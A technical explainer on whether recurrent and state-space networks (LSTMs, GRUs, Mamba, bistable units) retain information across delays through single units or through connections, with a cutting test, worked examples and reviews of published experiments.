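# How recurrent and state-space neural networks hold information across delays: telling memory kept by single units from memory kept by connections

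## Recurrent networks, state-space models and the problem of the delay

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input with a vector carried over from the previous step, called the hidden state. Each coordinate of the hidden state is a unit. State-space models are closely related and consist of layers that each update a hidden state by a linear rule. Since 2023 they have become a serious alternative to the transformer in language modelling, because the computation needed to produce the next word does not grow with the length of the text before it.

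In both recurrent networks and state-space models, the output may depend on something that arrived hundreds or thousands of steps earlier, and every step in between rewrites the hidden state. The information can last because each unit keeps most of its own value from one step to the next. It can also last because the units keep driving one another, which preserves the pattern across them even though each unit alone would lose its value quickly. A state that the units preserve on their own is unit-held, and a state that depends on the connections is circuit-held. The test is to cut every influence between units and see whether the state survives. Neuroscientists ask much the same question about brains. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024), in *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, divide the proposed explanations for slow neural activity into cellular and synaptic mechanisms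 and network connectivity.

### A cue, a run of empty steps, a response

A delay task can have two kinds of trial. On the first step, the network receives a cue, either "left" or "right". For the next 100 steps, which are the delay, it receives the same blank input every time. It then receives a go signal, identical on all trials, and has to answer with the cue.

At the go signal, the output depends only on the current input and the hidden state from the step before. The input is the same on left and right trials, so if the hidden state were the same too, the outputs would be identical and the network could do no better than chance. The hidden state at the end of the delay must therefore differ between left and right trials. Since the last blank input was also the same on both, the hidden state one step earlier must have differed as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step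 back to the cue. The difference can shrink or move between units, but it can't disappear at one step and come back at a later one.

Tests of this sort go back to the early 1990s. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, recall the "latch" problem, in which a network had to retain one bit from early in a sequence over a long gap. This problem largely motivated the LSTM, a gated network described below. Mozer and colleagues point out that the problem is trivial for a transformer. A transformer stores vectors for every past token and can read them when the go signal comes, so it doesn't have to preserve the cue through 100 updates.

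### Four update rules

The oldest of the four rules is the leaky recurrent network:

h(t) = (1 − α)·h(t−1) + α·φ(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t and x(t) is the input. W is the matrix of connections, and its entry in row i and column j is the strength with which unit j drives unit i. U holds the weights from the input, b is a constant offset for each unit, and φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which acts on each number separately. The leak rate α lies between 0 and 1. The first term is what a unit keeps of its own old value, and the second is what it receives. (The diagonal entries of W, through which a unit drives itself, belong to the unit's own update.)

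With α = 0.05 and no drive, a unit retains 95% of its state per step, which leaves 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%, after 100 steps. If a network with this leak still answers correctly after such a delay, the connections in W are probably holding the information. The rule is a simplified model of a nerve cell, where α is the length of a time step divided by the cell's membrane time constant. Zeraati and colleagues give 5 to 50 milliseconds as typical for that constant in models, while recorded spiking activity has timescales of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. This gap doesn't prove that connections produce the longer timescales, since cells also have slower internal processes.

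The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a separate store, the cell c. In the form now standard, the cell follows

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·candidate(t)

where all the multiplications run unit by unit. The candidate is a proposed new value, which the network computes from x(t) and from its previous output h(t−1). The forget gate f(t) and the input gate i(t) are numbers between 0 and 1, one of each for every cell. A gate, in general, is a number that the network computes afresh at each step and that sets how much of the old state stays. If f = 1 and i = 0 throughout the delay, the cell keeps its value exactly. If f = 0.999 it still has about 90% after 100 steps. A third gate scales what the cell passes on as h(t), and the hidden state in the sense used here comprises both c and h.

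In this rule, no matrix mixes the cells, so each cell's previous value, c(t−1), directly enters only its own update. An LSTM's memory can still depend on connections between units, because the gates f(t) and i(t) depend on the whole vector h(t−1). A cell may keep its value only because other units keep its forget gate near 1. Whether that counts as retention by the unit or by the circuit depends on which connections one cuts to test it.

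The linear state-space layer drops the nonlinearity:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

A is a square matrix. Its diagonal entries set how much of its own value each unit keeps, and its other entries set how much each unit receives from the others. B maps the input into the state, and a third matrix, C, maps the state to the output. Because the update is linear, the difference between a left and a right trial after k blank steps is exactly Aᵏ times the difference the cue made at the start. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, note that the most popular choice for A is a diagonal matrix. It is chosen for speed, since a diagonal matrix of size N has only N numbers to store and multiply, while a full one has N². In a diagonal layer, no stored value directly affects another.

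In all of this A is the same at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the retention depend on the input. For one coordinate of the state, the rule in the notation of Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, is

h(t) = exp(Δ(t)·a)·h(t−1) + Δ(t)·B(t)·x(t)

The number a is negative and fixed after training, while the gate Δ(t) is positive and computed by the layer from its current input. The retention factor exp(Δ·a) therefore always lies between 0 and 1. When a = −1, a gate of Δ = 0.05 retains 95% of the old value in that step, and Δ = 3 retains about 5%. Δ also multiplies the incoming term, so a large Δ overwrites the state with the current input, and a small Δ preserves the state and adds little of the input.

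Over a delay the retention factors multiply, so the values of Δ add up. The fraction of the cue that remains is exp(a·S), where S is the sum of Δ over the blank steps. With a = −1, a hundred steps at Δ = 0.05 leave under 1% of the cue, and keeping 90% requires an average Δ of about 0.001. A single step with Δ = 3 anywhere in the delay cuts the stored value to about a twentieth, even if Δ is close to zero at the other 99 steps.

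This is less of a departure from the older networks than the exponential suggests. Gu and Dao proved that in the simplest case, with one state coordinate per channel, a = −1 and B = 1, their layer reduces to h(t) = (1 − g)·h(t−1) + g·x(t), where g is an ordinary gate between 0 and 1. That is a leaky unit whose leak rate depends on the input. (The proof uses a slightly different weight on the input. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code of Mamba uses plain Δ there. The retention factor is the same in both.)

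Input-dependence greatly improves accuracy on Selective Copying, a harder delay task in which the tokens to copy arrive at random places among filler. The delay varies, so no fixed schedule of retention fits every sequence. In Gu and Dao's test, a layer with fixed coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same network with the selective layer reached 97.0%. The comparison made Δ, B and C input-dependent all at once, so it doesn't isolate Δ, though they regard Δ as the main source of the gain. They also tried the fixed layer inside the full Mamba block, which has a second multiplicative branch, and it reached 56.4%. This branch is also called a gate, but it scales the layer's output at the current step and doesn't affect how much of the state survives to the next. Experiments on "the gate" in Mamba may therefore concern either this branch or the selective mechanism that controls retention.

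### Channels and heads

A Mamba layer has thousands of channels, or parallel streams of numbers, each with a small hidden state. In the original model, now often called Mamba-1, every channel has its own Δ. The coordinates within a channel share that Δ but have different values of a, which start at −1, −2, −3 and so on. At Δ = 0.05, the coordinate with a = −1 keeps 95% of its value per step and the one with a = −10 keeps 61%. Each channel therefore has both fast and slow coordinates, and its gate speeds up or slows down all of them together.

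Mamba-2 gates its state more coarsely than Mamba-1. Dao and Gu grouped the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gave each head a single a and a single Δ, so every number in the head's state shrinks by the same factor at a given step. They accepted a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training. Jiang and Zhang (2026) conclude in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that the natural unit for analyzing the trained model therefore moves from the channel to the head. Each layer has 5,120 channels in the Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters and 80 heads in the Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion. "Unit" therefore means a channel in work on Mamba-1 and a head in work on Mamba-2, and in both cases it is a group of coordinates that share one gate.

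The stored values of different channels don't mix, but the input to one channel can change how fast another channel's values fade, because the layer computes each Δ from a weighted sum that can include all of its current inputs. Unlike the gates of an LSTM, these gates don't depend on the layer's own previous state.

### Weights stay fixed during the delay

Even when memory is "kept by connections", the information is in the network's activity throughout the delay, as it is when single units keep it. The connections can regenerate that activity faster than it decays. The weights can't store which cue came, because they are fixed after training and the network has the same W, or the same A, on left and right trials. Gates do change during the delay, but they are also activity, which the fixed weights compute anew at every step.

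Brains are different in this respect. Zeraati and colleagues list short-term plasticity, in which a synapse briefly changes strength after use, among the possible sources of slow activity, so a biological connection may carry a trace of the cue itself. Machine learning researchers sometimes loosely call the matrix-shaped hidden state of some models "fast weights". By the definition above it is hidden state, since the model carries it from step to step and rewrites it as it reads.

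### What depends on the answer

Setting the right units to zero once should erase a unit-held item from a model's hidden state in the middle of a long text, because nothing else in the state will restore it. If the item is circuit-held, the remaining units may restore the pattern within a few steps, so a lasting edit has to change the connections or the gates. In steering, a change added to a unit lasts about as long as the unit's own retention allows, unless the rest of the circuit damps or amplifies it. Monitoring can look for unit-held information in the units that received it, but interactions between units can move circuit-held information elsewhere before the output uses it.

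Researchers can do useful work on these networks without a theory of how information persists in them. The EleutherAI paper *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* applied three techniques from transformer research to Mamba and to RWKV, another recurrent language model: steering the output by adding a vector to the network's activity, reading the developing prediction from intermediate layers, and recovering correct answers from models fine-tuned to give false ones. Most of them worked, and some improved when they used the compressed state. But successfully steering an output doesn't reveal which units kept the information, and Jiang and Zhang warn against assuming that the units that respond most strongly to a probe are the mechanism itself.

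These models are now large. NVIDIA describes its open Nemotron 3 models as hybrids that combine Mamba layers with transformer layers and accept up to a million tokens of context. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*, the Super model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA gives 550 billion and 55 billion for Ultra. Lahoti and colleagues also count models from the Kimi and Tencent Hunyuan teams among the large hybrids, and Mozer and colleagues cite Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI described in 2026. Some of these models replace Mamba with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Its update matrix isn't diagonal, so stored values do mix.

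In a hybrid model, a correct answer after a long delay no longer proves that the recurrent state carried the cue, because a few attention layers are enough to look back at the cue. Designers add attention layers for that purpose. NVIDIA credits the Mamba layers with efficiency on long inputs and the transformer layers with precise recall of specific facts. Dao and Gu had found that models worked best when about one layer in ten was an attention layer. NVIDIA reports that Ultra scores 95% on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, at a million tokens, but that score is for the whole model and does not measure how long the Mamba layers hold information.

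## What it means for a unit, or for connections, to hold a state

"Where is the memory?" combines three questions whose answers can differ within one network: where in the hidden state an observer can read the stored information, what keeps that information from decaying, and which parts of the state the output depends on.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a trained language model with two layers of 650 units. In a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the model has to carry the singular number of "boy" past the plural "cars" to choose the right verb form. Many units carried the number for the first few words, and a linear decoder could read it even without the two most important units. At the second noun, however, its predictions reversed, because the remaining units had switched to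 the number of the latest noun. The model's output depended on those two units, 776 for plural subjects and 988 for singular ones. When the two nouns differed in number, setting the relevant unit to zero reduced accuracy to about chance. Another unit, 1150, tracks whether the sentence is still between its subject and its main verb, and its connections push the forget gates of 776 and 988 towards 1. It appears to help those units keep the number, but not to store the number itself.

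A decoder tests whether the information can be read out, and removing a unit mainly tests whether the output depends on that unit. Finding out what keeps the information from decaying requires intervening directly on how it is retained.

### The cutting test

The test uses two trials that differ only in the cue. The network takes in the cue normally. The experimenter then cuts all connections between different units for the blank steps of the delay and restores them before the go signal. The connections are left intact during the cue because the information might otherwise never reach the units that usually store it. They are restored before the go signal because the output might otherwise fail to use a state that had survived.

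The state is unit-held if the difference between the two trials survives the cut, and circuit-held if it survives only in the intact network. A natural measure is the ratio

R(k) = D_cut(k) / D_intact(k)

where D(k) is the size of the difference between the two hidden states after k blank steps. R = 1 means that the cut cost nothing, and R = 0 means that it cost everything.

Two small networks show the extremes. In network A, each unit keeps 0.95 of its own value per step:

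h₁(t) = 0.95·h₁(t−1), h₂(t) = 0.95·h₂(t−1)

In network B, each unit keeps nothing and receives 0.95 of the other's value:

h₁(t) = 0.95·h₂(t−1), h₂(t) = 0.95·h₁(t−1)

Suppose a left cue sets both units to 1 and a right cue leaves both at 0, so the difference between the trials starts at (1, 1). In both networks, this difference falls to (0.95, 0.95) after one step and to 0.95 to the power 20, or about 0.358, per unit after 20 steps. Recordings of these trials therefore can't distinguish A from B. Cutting the cross-connections can, because A has none and is unchanged, while B loses the difference after one step.

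A different cue would have distinguished B from A. Starting from (1, 0), network A keeps the value in unit 1, while in B the value alternates between units 1 and 2, so that unit 1 holds 0.358 after 20 steps and unit 2 holds 0.341 after 21.

Most networks lie somewhere between A and B. The table adds three two-unit networks that also start from (1, 1).

| Each unit keeps | Each unit receives from the other | Left per unit after 20 steps, intact | Left per unit after 20 steps, cut | R(20) |
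|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (network A) | 0 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 1 |
| 0 (network B) | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.358 | 0.122 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.358 | about 0.000001 | about 0.000003 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.039 | 0.358 | 9.2 |

In the third row, about a third of the signal remains at 20 steps when the connections are cut, but at 100 steps R is below half a percent. The same network's memory therefore looks partly unit-held over a short delay and circuit-held over a long one. In the fourth row, each unit supplies more than half of its own next value, but R is still practically zero because the losses compound at every step. R therefore estimates how much of the signal would remain without the connections, not how much the units and connections each contribute. In the last row, cutting the connections makes the memory last longer.

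To use these working definitions, we have to specify a delay and a pair of trials, and decide how much signal is enough. A third of the original difference is enough for a noiseless readout that only compares two values, but may be useless to a noisy one. In a nonlinear network, the cut can also move units into a range where they behave differently, which the linear examples don't show.

*Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum* (Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) makes the closest published distinction. It gives each unit a trainable timescale τ, so that at the paper's usual step length the unit keeps 1 − 1/τ of its own value per step. Units in network A have τ = 20, and units in network B have τ = 1. According to the paper, a unit with τ = 1 has no memory in isolation, and only interactions between units can store anything. The paper also uses a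 network-mediated timescale, which describes a unit's activity inside the working network. This timescale depends on both τ and the connections, so a long one doesn't by itself show that the connections hold the state.

### Self-connections and the choice of unit

A unit can also have a connection to itself. Take a leaky unit with a leak rate of 0.5, a self-connection of 0.9 and, for simplicity, no nonlinearity. At each step it keeps 0.5 of its value directly and gets back another 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 through the self-connection, for a total of 0.95. The cutting test doesn't remove connections from a unit to itself, so the state is unit-held.

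Setting the whole connection matrix to zero gives a different result because it also removes the self-connection. The unit then keeps only half of its state at each step, and about a millionth is left after 20 steps. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding self-connections from the matrix, so a unit's own memory depends only on τ.

The convention has larger consequences when one unit of a model stands for many cells. Suarez-Perez, Harish and Hansel (2021), in *Network mechanisms of working memory*, describe a group of N neurons that excite one another, each connection having strength J/N. Since all the neurons receive the same input, their settled activity m obeys a single equation:

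m = g(C + J·m + I)

Here C is a background input, I is the input from outside, and g converts total input into a firing rate. The same equation describes one unit with a self-connection of strength J. If each neuron counts as a unit, the state is circuit-held, because each neuron's feedback from itself has strength at most J/N and the cut removes the rest. If the whole group counts as one unit, the state is unit-held, even though the activity is the same.

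A change of coordinates can do this as well. The sum of network B's two units keeps 0.95 of itself per step, like a unit of network A. The definitions therefore refer to units as the architecture defines them, and any result of the test depends on that choice.

### Units built to be bistable

Network A's units forget slowly. A bistable unit need not forget at all, because it has two stable values and stays at whichever one an input last pushed it to. De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, start from a leaky unit with feedback from itself:

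h(t) = (1 − c)·h(t−1) + c·tanh(x(t) + (β + 1)·h(t−1))

With no input and β = −1.5, every starting value decays to the same resting point. With β = 1.5, positive starting values settle near +1 and negative ones near −1, so the unit keeps the sign of its starting value indefinitely, but not the exact value. The unit holds this memory, because all of the feedback comes from the unit itself.

The Bistable Memory Recurrent Unit (BMRU) switches directly between two stable states instead of settling gradually. It computes a candidate value and a threshold from the current input. If the candidate's absolute value is below the threshold, the unit keeps its old state exactly. Otherwise the state becomes one of two opposite values, according to the candidate's sign. With stable values of +1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, the successive candidates 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.6 produce the states +1, +1, +1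 and −1. Neither the candidate nor the threshold depends on any unit's previous state, so the layer has no recurrent connections between units to cut, and R is 1 for every delay.

De Geeter and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a number from the first step after 100 steps of random numbers, then tested them on sequences of up to 100,000 steps. When the later numbers were small, the BMRU network's error didn't depend on the length of the sequence. When the later numbers were as large as the one to remember, some of them crossed the threshold and overwrote the stored state. The comparison network, built from Linear Recurrent Units, lost the number as the sequences grew longer. A Linear Recurrent Unit is a diagonal state-space layer, so its values don't mix, and neither do those of a BMRU. Both networks hold their information in units, but they differ in how long the units keep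 it. Because a BMRU has only two possible values, the network has to spread one real number over many units, though each unit keeps its part independently of the others.

The implemented rule does not correct a state that an experimenter has altered, which matters for experiments. An intermediate version in the derivation resets the state to the nearer stable value whenever the input is zero, so a state moved from 1 to 0.7 would return to 1. The implemented version copies the old state, which in normal running is always one of the two stable values. If an experimenter sets the state to 0.7, it stays there until a strong input arrives.

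Bistable units have been hard to train. In *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs*, Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) trace this to the overwriting step. The new state doesn't depend on the old one, so the training signal can't travel back past that step. On handwritten digits presented pixel by pixel, a 32-unit version of the original design reached about 30% accuracy. Their cumulative variant, which adds the new value to the old state, reached 96%. It still copies its state exactly between updates, so the memory is still kept by single units.

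### Gates that other units hold open

LSTM cells are harder to classify, because other units help to set a cell's forget gate. Suppose that cell 1 stores the cue as +1 or −1, that its input gate stays at zero during the delay, and that its forget gate is

f = σ(−2 + 10·u)

where u is the output of a second unit and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second unit stays at u = 0.9 throughout the delay on left and right trials alike, so it carries no information about the cue. The gate is then σ(7), or 0.9991, and cell 1 still has 91% of its value after 100 steps.

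An experimenter can cut the second unit's influence on cell 1 in two ways. The first is to freeze the gate by recording its values in the intact network and replaying them during the cut. Cell 1 again retains 91%, and R = 1. The second is to let the gate recompute without the second unit. The gate then falls to σ(−2), or 0.12, so cell 1 keeps 12% of its value after one step and 1.4% after two, and R is practically zero.

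When its gate is frozen, cell 1 copies the stored value without any other unit supplying it again, but when the gate is recomputed, cell 1 stops copying unless another unit keeps the gate open. Taken literally, the definition requires the gate to be recomputed, because one unit can influence another through it. The state is therefore circuit-held, and counts as unit-held only if the gates are taken as given. Someone monitoring the network for the cue should look at cell 1, but someone who wants to erase the cue can switch off the other unit without touching cell 1.

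Freezing the gates can also mislead. Suppose a cell stores +1 on every trial and its gate stays open only after a left cue, so the cell ends near 1 on left trials and near 0 on right ones. If the experimenter replays each trial's own gate values, the difference remains after the cut, but only because the replayed gates supply it. Replaying the same series of gate values on both kinds of trial avoids this, and in this example the difference then disappears.

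Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, give a formula that separates these routes. It applies to the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, whose rule is

h(t) = z(t)·h(t−1) + (1 − z(t))·φ(y(t))

The update gate z acts as the forget gate, and φ(y) is the proposed new value. Both depend on the previous state of all units, and y also depends on it through a reset gate. A small change in one unit's state can affect the next state in three ways. First, it persists directly in the same unit, scaled by z. Second, it changes the proposed values of all units, partly through the reset gate. Third, it changes their update gates, with an effect proportional to h(t−1) − φ(y(t)), the gap between the old value and the proposed one. Freezing the gates removes the third effect and the reset gate's part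 of the second.

The formula holds for small changes, but the cutting test makes a large one. In the LSTM example, the slope of cell 1's next value with respect to u is 10 × f × (1 − f), which is only 0.009 because a gate so close to 1 barely responds to a slight change. Yet removing u destroys the memory within two steps. An analysis based only on small changes could therefore miss a unit that the memory completely depends on.

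In the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the connections from unit 1150 to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are far stronger than almost any others those gates receive, at 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean. Its connections to their input gates are strongly negative, which protects the stored grammatical number from new words. This evidence comes from weights and activity, however, and the experimenters didn't cut these connections or freeze the gates. When they removed units one at a time, only the removal of 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance in the hard sentences. If 1150 alone kept the forget gates open, removing it should have had the same effect, so something else probably helps keep them open.

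Researchers have described gated memory at the level of both the network and the single cell. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) attributes the memory of standard gated cells to the network, because connection weights across the whole layer shape it, and contrasts this with bistable neurons that hold information on their own. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) emphasize the cell, writing its content as a sum of past candidate values, each multiplied by its input gate and every later forget gate.

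They also trained LSTMs whose gates and candidates depend only on the layer's current input, so the units in a layer can't influence one another's memory. In one language-modelling setup, this version reached a perplexity of 83.3 against 83.9 for the full LSTM (lower is better). In a larger setup it was worse, at 82.9 against 78.8, and in translation its BLEU score was 36.98 against 38.19 (higher is better). Interaction between units thus adds little on these tasks. But these networks learned without the interaction from the start and could find other solutions, so we can't tell from their scores what would happen if an ordinary trained LSTM's gates suddenly lost their input from other units.

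### States that need units and connections together

Some states depend on both a property of the unit and input from other units. Suppose a unit switches on when its input exceeds 0.8, switches off when its input drops below 0.3, and otherwise stays as it is. A left cue switches it on and a right cue switches it off. During the delay, the rest of the network supplies an input of 0.5 on every trial. If the experimenter cuts that input to zero, the unit switches off whatever the cue was, and R = 0. But the other units never carried the cue, so the memory survives if the experimenter replaces their input with a constant 0.5.

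Freezing a gate is an example of the same procedure. Replacing an influence with the same constant on both trials removes any information it carried but keeps its support for the memory, while deleting it removes both. Running both versions shows whether the other units renew the stored information or only provide the conditions in which it lasts.

Suarez-Perez and colleagues built a larger-scale model that works this way. A monkey sees a flash at some point around a circle and has to look at that point several seconds later. In the model, one group of neurons represents the direction by a "bump", a cluster of active neurons that prefer similar directions. The bump lasts only while the group receives enough input. A second group is bistable. A flash anywhere on the circle switches it on, and it then supplies the input the bump needs. In their simulation, a flash of 0.3 seconds left a bump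 that persisted until a reset signal arrived at 3 seconds.

Deleting the connections from the bistable group to the direction-selective neurons would end the bump. By the model's equations, replacing them with a constant input of the same strength would preserve it, so those connections don't carry the direction. With neurons as the units, the direction is still circuit-held in both versions of the test, because the bump depends on connections among the direction-selective neurons.

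Units and connections can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A network that holds a graded value through feedback alone needs nearly exact connection strengths. If network B's 0.95 became 1.01, its activity would grow to 2.7 times its starting value in 100 steps, and at 0.99 it would shrink to 37%. *Graded persisting activity of heterogeneous neuron ensembles subject to white noises* describes earlier models in which recurrent networks of bistable units worked without such careful tuning, plausibly because small errors in its input don't switch a bistable unit's state. It is less clear whether brains use this arrangement, since the same paper cites reports that the goldfish neurons whose persistent activity helps control eye movements are not bistable.

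## Time constants of single units and of the whole network

Comparing how fast a unit's activity fades on its own and inside the network is less drastic than cutting connections. The single-unit time constant is the number of steps an isolated unit's activity takes to fall to about 37% (1/e) of its starting value. The network time constant is the same measure for that unit while the rest of the network is running.

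A unit that keeps a fraction λ of its value per step has a time constant of −1/ln λ steps, or 19.5 steps for λ = 0.95. Most of the studies below instead report a leak parameter τ, where the unit keeps a fraction 1 − 1/τ of its value per step. τ nearly equals the time constant when it is large but not when it is small: a unit with τ = 2 falls to 37% of its value in 1.4 steps, not 2. Experimenters can read τ from a trained model, but they usually have to estimate the network time constant from activity.

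### Fitting the autocorrelation

The usual estimate comes from the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a unit's activity at one step and its activity k steps later. If it shrinks slowly as k grows, the activity changes slowly. A slowly changing input would make even a unit with no memory look slow, so Khajehabdollahi and colleagues drove their trained networks with random bits. They averaged each unit's autocorrelation over ten runs of 100,000 steps and fitted it with a single exponential and with a sum of two:

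c·exp(−k/τ₁) + (1 − c)·exp(−k/τ₂)

They chose between the two fits with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. When two exponentials fitted better, they took the slower one as the network time constant. When one was enough, they treated the unit's own constant and the network constant as equal. On a logarithmic scale the two-exponential curve starts steeply and then flattens. They attribute the steep part to the unit's own leak and the flatter part to the network. (In a linear network the time constants follow from the eigenvalues of the update matrix, but there is no general formula for nonlinear networks.)

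A slow autocorrelation alone can't distinguish a slow unit from a fast unit in a slow network. In network A, each unit keeps 0.95 of its own value at each step, and in network B, each unit receives 0.95 of the other's. If both units of a network receive the same stream of random numbers, the autocorrelation at a lag of k steps is again the same in A and B. It is 0.95 to the power k, which gives a network time constant of 19.5 steps. The single-unit time constant is 19.5 steps in A and zero in B.

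Fitting a second exponential doesn't always recover the unit's own time constant either. For example, if two units each keep 0.90 of their own value per step, receive 0.05 of the other's, and have independent noise, their sum keeps 0.95 per step and their difference keeps 0.85. The autocorrelation of either unit is 0.74·0.95ᵏ + 0.26·0.85ᵏ, with time constants of 19.5 and 6.2 steps, but an isolated unit has a time constant of 9.5 steps. The early slope is a better guide in a large network if each unit's activity is only weakly correlated with that of the units driving it.

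Autocorrelation can also miss a memory entirely. Suppose the first unit in a chain of 20 copies a stream of random bits, and each later unit copies the value that the unit before it held one step earlier. The chain always holds the last 20 bits, but each unit's activity is a delayed copy of the random stream, so its autocorrelation is zero at every lag above zero.

### Two curricula for one task

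Khajehabdollahi and colleagues trained networks of 500 leaky units, adjusting each unit's τ together with the connection weights. The networks received one random bit per step and had to answer at every step. In N-delayed match-to-sample, the network outputs whether the current bit equals the one from N − 1 steps earlier. In N-parity, it outputs whether the last N bits contain an odd number of ones. Both tasks require the network to keep the last N bits in order as new ones arrive. This is harder for a slow unit than holding a cue through blank steps, because the unit adds each new bit to what remains of the earlier ones.

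Networks trained directly on a large N did badly, and in the parity task they struggled above N = 10. The experimenters therefore started at N = 2 and moved to N + 1 whenever accuracy reached 98%. In the single-head curriculum, the network has to solve only the current N. In the multi-head curriculum, it gets an extra output, or head, for each new N and has to keep solving all the earlier ones.

| | Single-head | Multi-head |
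|---|---|---|
| Largest N in parity | about 35 | 100 or more |
| Largest N in match-to-sample | about 90 | 100 or more |
| Average τ as N grows | rises | falls towards 1 |
| Average network time constant as N grows | rises | rises, then levels off |
| Parity with τ fixed at 1 for all units | worse than with trained τ | as good as with trained τ |
| Average incoming weight as N grows | strongly negative | near zero |

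Training stopped once a network had solved N = 101, so the multi-head networks may not have reached their limit.

The multi-head network with τ fixed at 1 is the clearest case of memory held by connections, because its units, like those of network B, keep nothing of their own values. Fixing τ at 2 or 3 made multi-head networks much worse at this task. A likely reason is that slower units blur successive bits together. In further runs, each bit lasted 2 to 10 steps, and τ in the multi-head networks stayed close to that duration. The leaks seem to have matched the pace of the input, while the connections held the memory.

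The single-head networks needed longer leaks, but this doesn't show that single units held the memory. Even a unit with τ = 10 keeps only 4% of a bit after 30 steps, mixed with all the bits that came later. The networks also needed their connections to stay stable. In the single-head network tested, weakening the negative weights by no more than 10% made the activity explode. These networks relied on slow leaks, but we don't know how much information the units would have kept alone, because the experimenters didn't cut all connections during a delay.

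The summed activity of the whole population does not reveal the difference either. Its time constant rose with N under both curricula and reached comparable values. Someone who recorded only this sum would see both kinds of network slow down as the task got harder, but could not tell that the leak time constants had lengthened in one and shortened in the other.

Both curricula used the same architecture and learning rule, and both produced networks that solve 30-bit parity. A network can therefore solve the same task by relying on slow units or without them, and what else it has to do during training affects which solution it finds. Intermediate solutions also exist. When the experimenters trained ten heads at a time and moved this window to larger N, the average τ still grew, but more slowly when the window moved in larger steps.

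### Removing units and disturbing parameters

If single-head networks rely on slow units, removing those units should reduce accuracy more than removing fast ones. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested this on the 20 units with the longest τ and the 20 with the shortest (each 4% of the network). They removed a unit by setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, then measured accuracy without retraining. They describe removing one unit at a time, so the results probably show how much individual units matter, not the effect of losing 20 at once.

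At small N, removing a unit changed accuracy by less than 1% under either curriculum. At N = 30, removing slow units did much more damage to single-head networks. Removals did less damage to multi-head networks, where losing units with τ = 1, which couldn't have stored anything alone, hurt accuracy more than losing slower ones. This fits the difference in leaks, but removing a unit deletes both its own memory and its part in the circuit.

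The experimenters also added random changes to all the connection weights or lengthened the leaks at random. Multi-head networks were more robust to both kinds of change, although a network that remembers through its connections might be expected to be especially sensitive to changes in the weights. For the weights, the advantage was clearest when the changes were between about 10% and 50% of the weights' overall size, and it disappeared when the changes were more than twice the weights' overall size. The significance tests pooled ten random changes to each of only four networks per curriculum, so the very small p-values overstate the independent evidence.

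Multi-head networks also kept more of what they had learned. Single-head networks that had moved on to a larger N failed at smaller ones, even when the experimenters trained a new output for the old task. So for some smaller N, the hidden state no longer held the answer in a form that a linear output could easily learn to use.

### Slow activity in networks of mostly fast units

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, compared ordinary multi-head networks with networks that grow. For each new N in the parity task, the growing network gains a module of 5 to 20 units, which starts as a copy of the previous module and receives input from it. Training then changes only the newest module. Average τ fell towards 1 in the ordinary networks and stayed about the same across modules in the growing ones. Network time constants rose with N in both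 types but were longer in the growing networks. One growing network reached N = 200.

In Hamidi and colleagues' disturbance experiment, randomly lengthening the leaks hurt the growing networks more than the ordinary ones. This complicates their conclusion that the trained leaks matter little for performance. A leak can stay the same as the task gets harder and still matter, perhaps because each module depends on the timing of the modules before it. Their results do support the narrower claim that these networks didn't meet greater memory demands by making their units slower. The connections from one module to the next were critical, because the networks failed from N = 3 onwards when the experimenters stopped training these connections after the first steps.

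Slow units were more useful in another task. In *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity*, Kurikawa (2025) trained networks of 160 fast units, with a time constant of 1, and 40 slow units, usually with a time constant of 10. Training didn't change these constants. The equations are in continuous time, so a unit with a constant of 1 may still retain something. The network receives a context cue and then two sensory cues, and the context determines which output should signal a match between the sensory cues. When all units had a constant of 1, no network learned the task. Training was fastest and most reliable when the slow units had a constant of about 10.

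The fast units responded more strongly to every signal, including the context. But in every network tested, silencing ten slow units increased the error more than silencing ten fast ones. Ten units are a quarter of the slow group and only a sixteenth of the fast group, so this comparison shows that slow units mattered more individually, but it is weaker evidence of how much each group mattered as a whole.

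Kurikawa then fitted autocorrelations and found average time constants of about 23 for the fast units and 38 for the slow ones. The slow units' time constant was ten times that of the fast units in isolation, but less than twice as long in the network. The exact ratio is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 59 for slow units with the same single-unit constant of 10. Kurikawa attributes much of the measured slowness to the timing of the task, so not all of it is evidence that the connections slow the units down.

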